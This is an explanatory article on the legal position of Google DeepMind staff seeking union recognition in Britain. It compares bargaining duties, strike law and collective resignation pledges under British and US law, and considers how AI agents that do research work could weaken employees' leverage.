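Another union could complicate an application for recognition. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported on 2 November that Google would let Prospect recruit at its UK offices under a new right of access. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition*, the committee must reject competing applications if each union has enough members in overlapping groups. It also cannot accept an application if the employer already recognises another independent union for even one worker in the group. Neither Google nor Prospect is known to be planning a competing application or a recognition agreement.

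By 1 December the 1,200 staff expected to vote soon, according to Steinhorn. The organisers wanted more than half of them to take part. The law does not require this, but it would make the result harder to dismiss. Recognition cases can be slow. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and more than a year later the Central Arbitration Committee declared that the union was not entitled to it (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

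### What a recognised union could bargain over

If the DeepMind unions win recognition, Google will have to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. British law sets that minimum for employers who refuse to deal with a union voluntarily, but the two sides can agree to negotiate over more. In May a Google spokesperson said the company had declined to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), although none of the staff's published demands concerned any of the three. Steinhorn reports that Google now argues that the law does not entitle staff to negotiate over contracts and technologies, which is correct for compulsory bargaining.

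If the two sides cannot agree on how to negotiate, the committee sets a procedure that a court can enforce. The unions could then make Google attend meetings and answer a pay claim, but could not make it agree to anything. Well-paid researchers can afford a smaller pay rise, so the unions could offer to accept one in return for an ethics body, but Google could decline to discuss it.

Even a signed agreement might not bind Google. British courts presume that a collective agreement is not a legal contract unless it states in writing that it is. Individual terms can still become part of each worker's contract if they are suitable for an employment contract. A right to refuse certain work would probably qualify, and an employee could then enforce it. A ban on selling AI to armies probably would not qualify, because it has little to do with any one person's job.

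Under US law, by contrast, an employer must bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", known as mandatory subjects. Either side may raise other lawful topics, called permissive subjects, but under a 1958 Supreme Court decision, *Borg-Warner*, neither may hold up an agreement by insisting on them. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company had dropped a nursing home as a customer and dismissed its staff there. The court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on those workers but not over the decision to drop the customer.

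The table applies both countries' rules to the DeepMind demands. The American answers are predictions, since no court has considered demands like these at an AI company.

| Demand | Must a British employer bargain? | Must an American employer bargain? |
|---|---|---|
| End military contracts | No | Almost certainly not |
| Restore the promise on weapons and surveillance | No | Probably not |
| Create an independent ethics body | No | Probably not, unless it dealt with discipline or assignments |
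| Let individuals refuse work on moral grounds | No | Probably, because it concerns duties and discipline |

American unions can also enforce a collective agreement in federal court. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won a contract under which studios cannot make them use AI to write. This protected their own work, which is a much easier subject to bargain over than a customer's use of a product.

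### Strikes and refusals

A British union can call a strike before an employer recognises it, but the strike must be over a trade dispute, which is one mainly about matters such as terms of employment, duties or discipline. In 1977 BBC technicians threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning added that it could have become one if the technicians had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. A judge in the House of Lords later warned that a union cannot turn any political quarrel into a trade dispute just by asking for a new contract term. The DeepMind staff would therefore have a stronger legal case striking for a right to refuse work than for an end to Google's military contracts, though a court might still rule against them.

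In May DeepMind staff in several countries were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve products such as Gemini but carry on with everything else. The government guide *Trade union requirements* explains that employees in Britain who take part in lawfully organised action are now protected against unfair dismissal however long the action lasts. Colleagues in America would be taking a bigger risk, because US labour law protects people who stop work completely but generally not those who refuse some of their tasks while drawing full pay.

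Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because models such as Gemini and Claude need continuous maintenance. This is an argument for a full strike, since maintenance would continue during a research strike and managers might not notice the damage until a later model fell short of their expectations.

### Promises to resign

Employees can also promise one another that they will resign if the company crosses a stated line. This promise binds only the signers, and only morally, because no court would order them to leave. The company can still cross the line if it can manage without them. The threat to resign worked at OpenAI in 2023 because nearly everyone had signed and Microsoft had offered them all jobs.

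Suppose 50 people know how to run a company's largest training jobs, and 40 of them give a lawyer signed promises to resign if the company trains a model above an agreed danger level without an outside review. The promises apply only if at least 30 of them resign together, so nobody would have to leave alone. Managers would know that skipping the review could stop the work for months.

The plan has several weak points. The signers need a trigger that they can all recognise, and the company may control the evidence that it has been reached. The company can also offer the ten most important people a large bonus to stay, or dismiss the organisers first. When the trigger is reached, some signers will be months away from receiving valuable shares. Those who leave may do the same work for a rival. Non-compete terms would delay this, and DeepMind has reportedly held some departing staff in Britain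 to them for up to a year, but California does not enforce them.

A promise to refuse only the disputed task is easier to keep. The signers keep their salaries and can see what happens next. But, as with the physicists' boycott of missile-defence money, the promise achieves little if others will do the work.

DeepMind's researchers are still hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing them and has had no layoffs for years, and that the technology changes too fast for newcomers to learn easily. But AI agents that can run experiments and maintain code may soon make even specialists less necessary. This would weaken a strike or a threat to resign, because the work could continue while managers looked for replacements.

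Employees' leverage may not decline steadily. If agents do nine-tenths of a project and the last tenth still needs people, those people can hold up the whole project. There would be fewer of them, so by Olson's reasoning they could organise more easily. The company could also buy their loyalty more cheaply, and their leverage would end when agents learned to do the remaining work.

DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. On that view, staff should use their leverage to win terms that somebody else can enforce. A contract or statute would still apply once AI agents do most of the research, but a threat to resign would then have very little effect.
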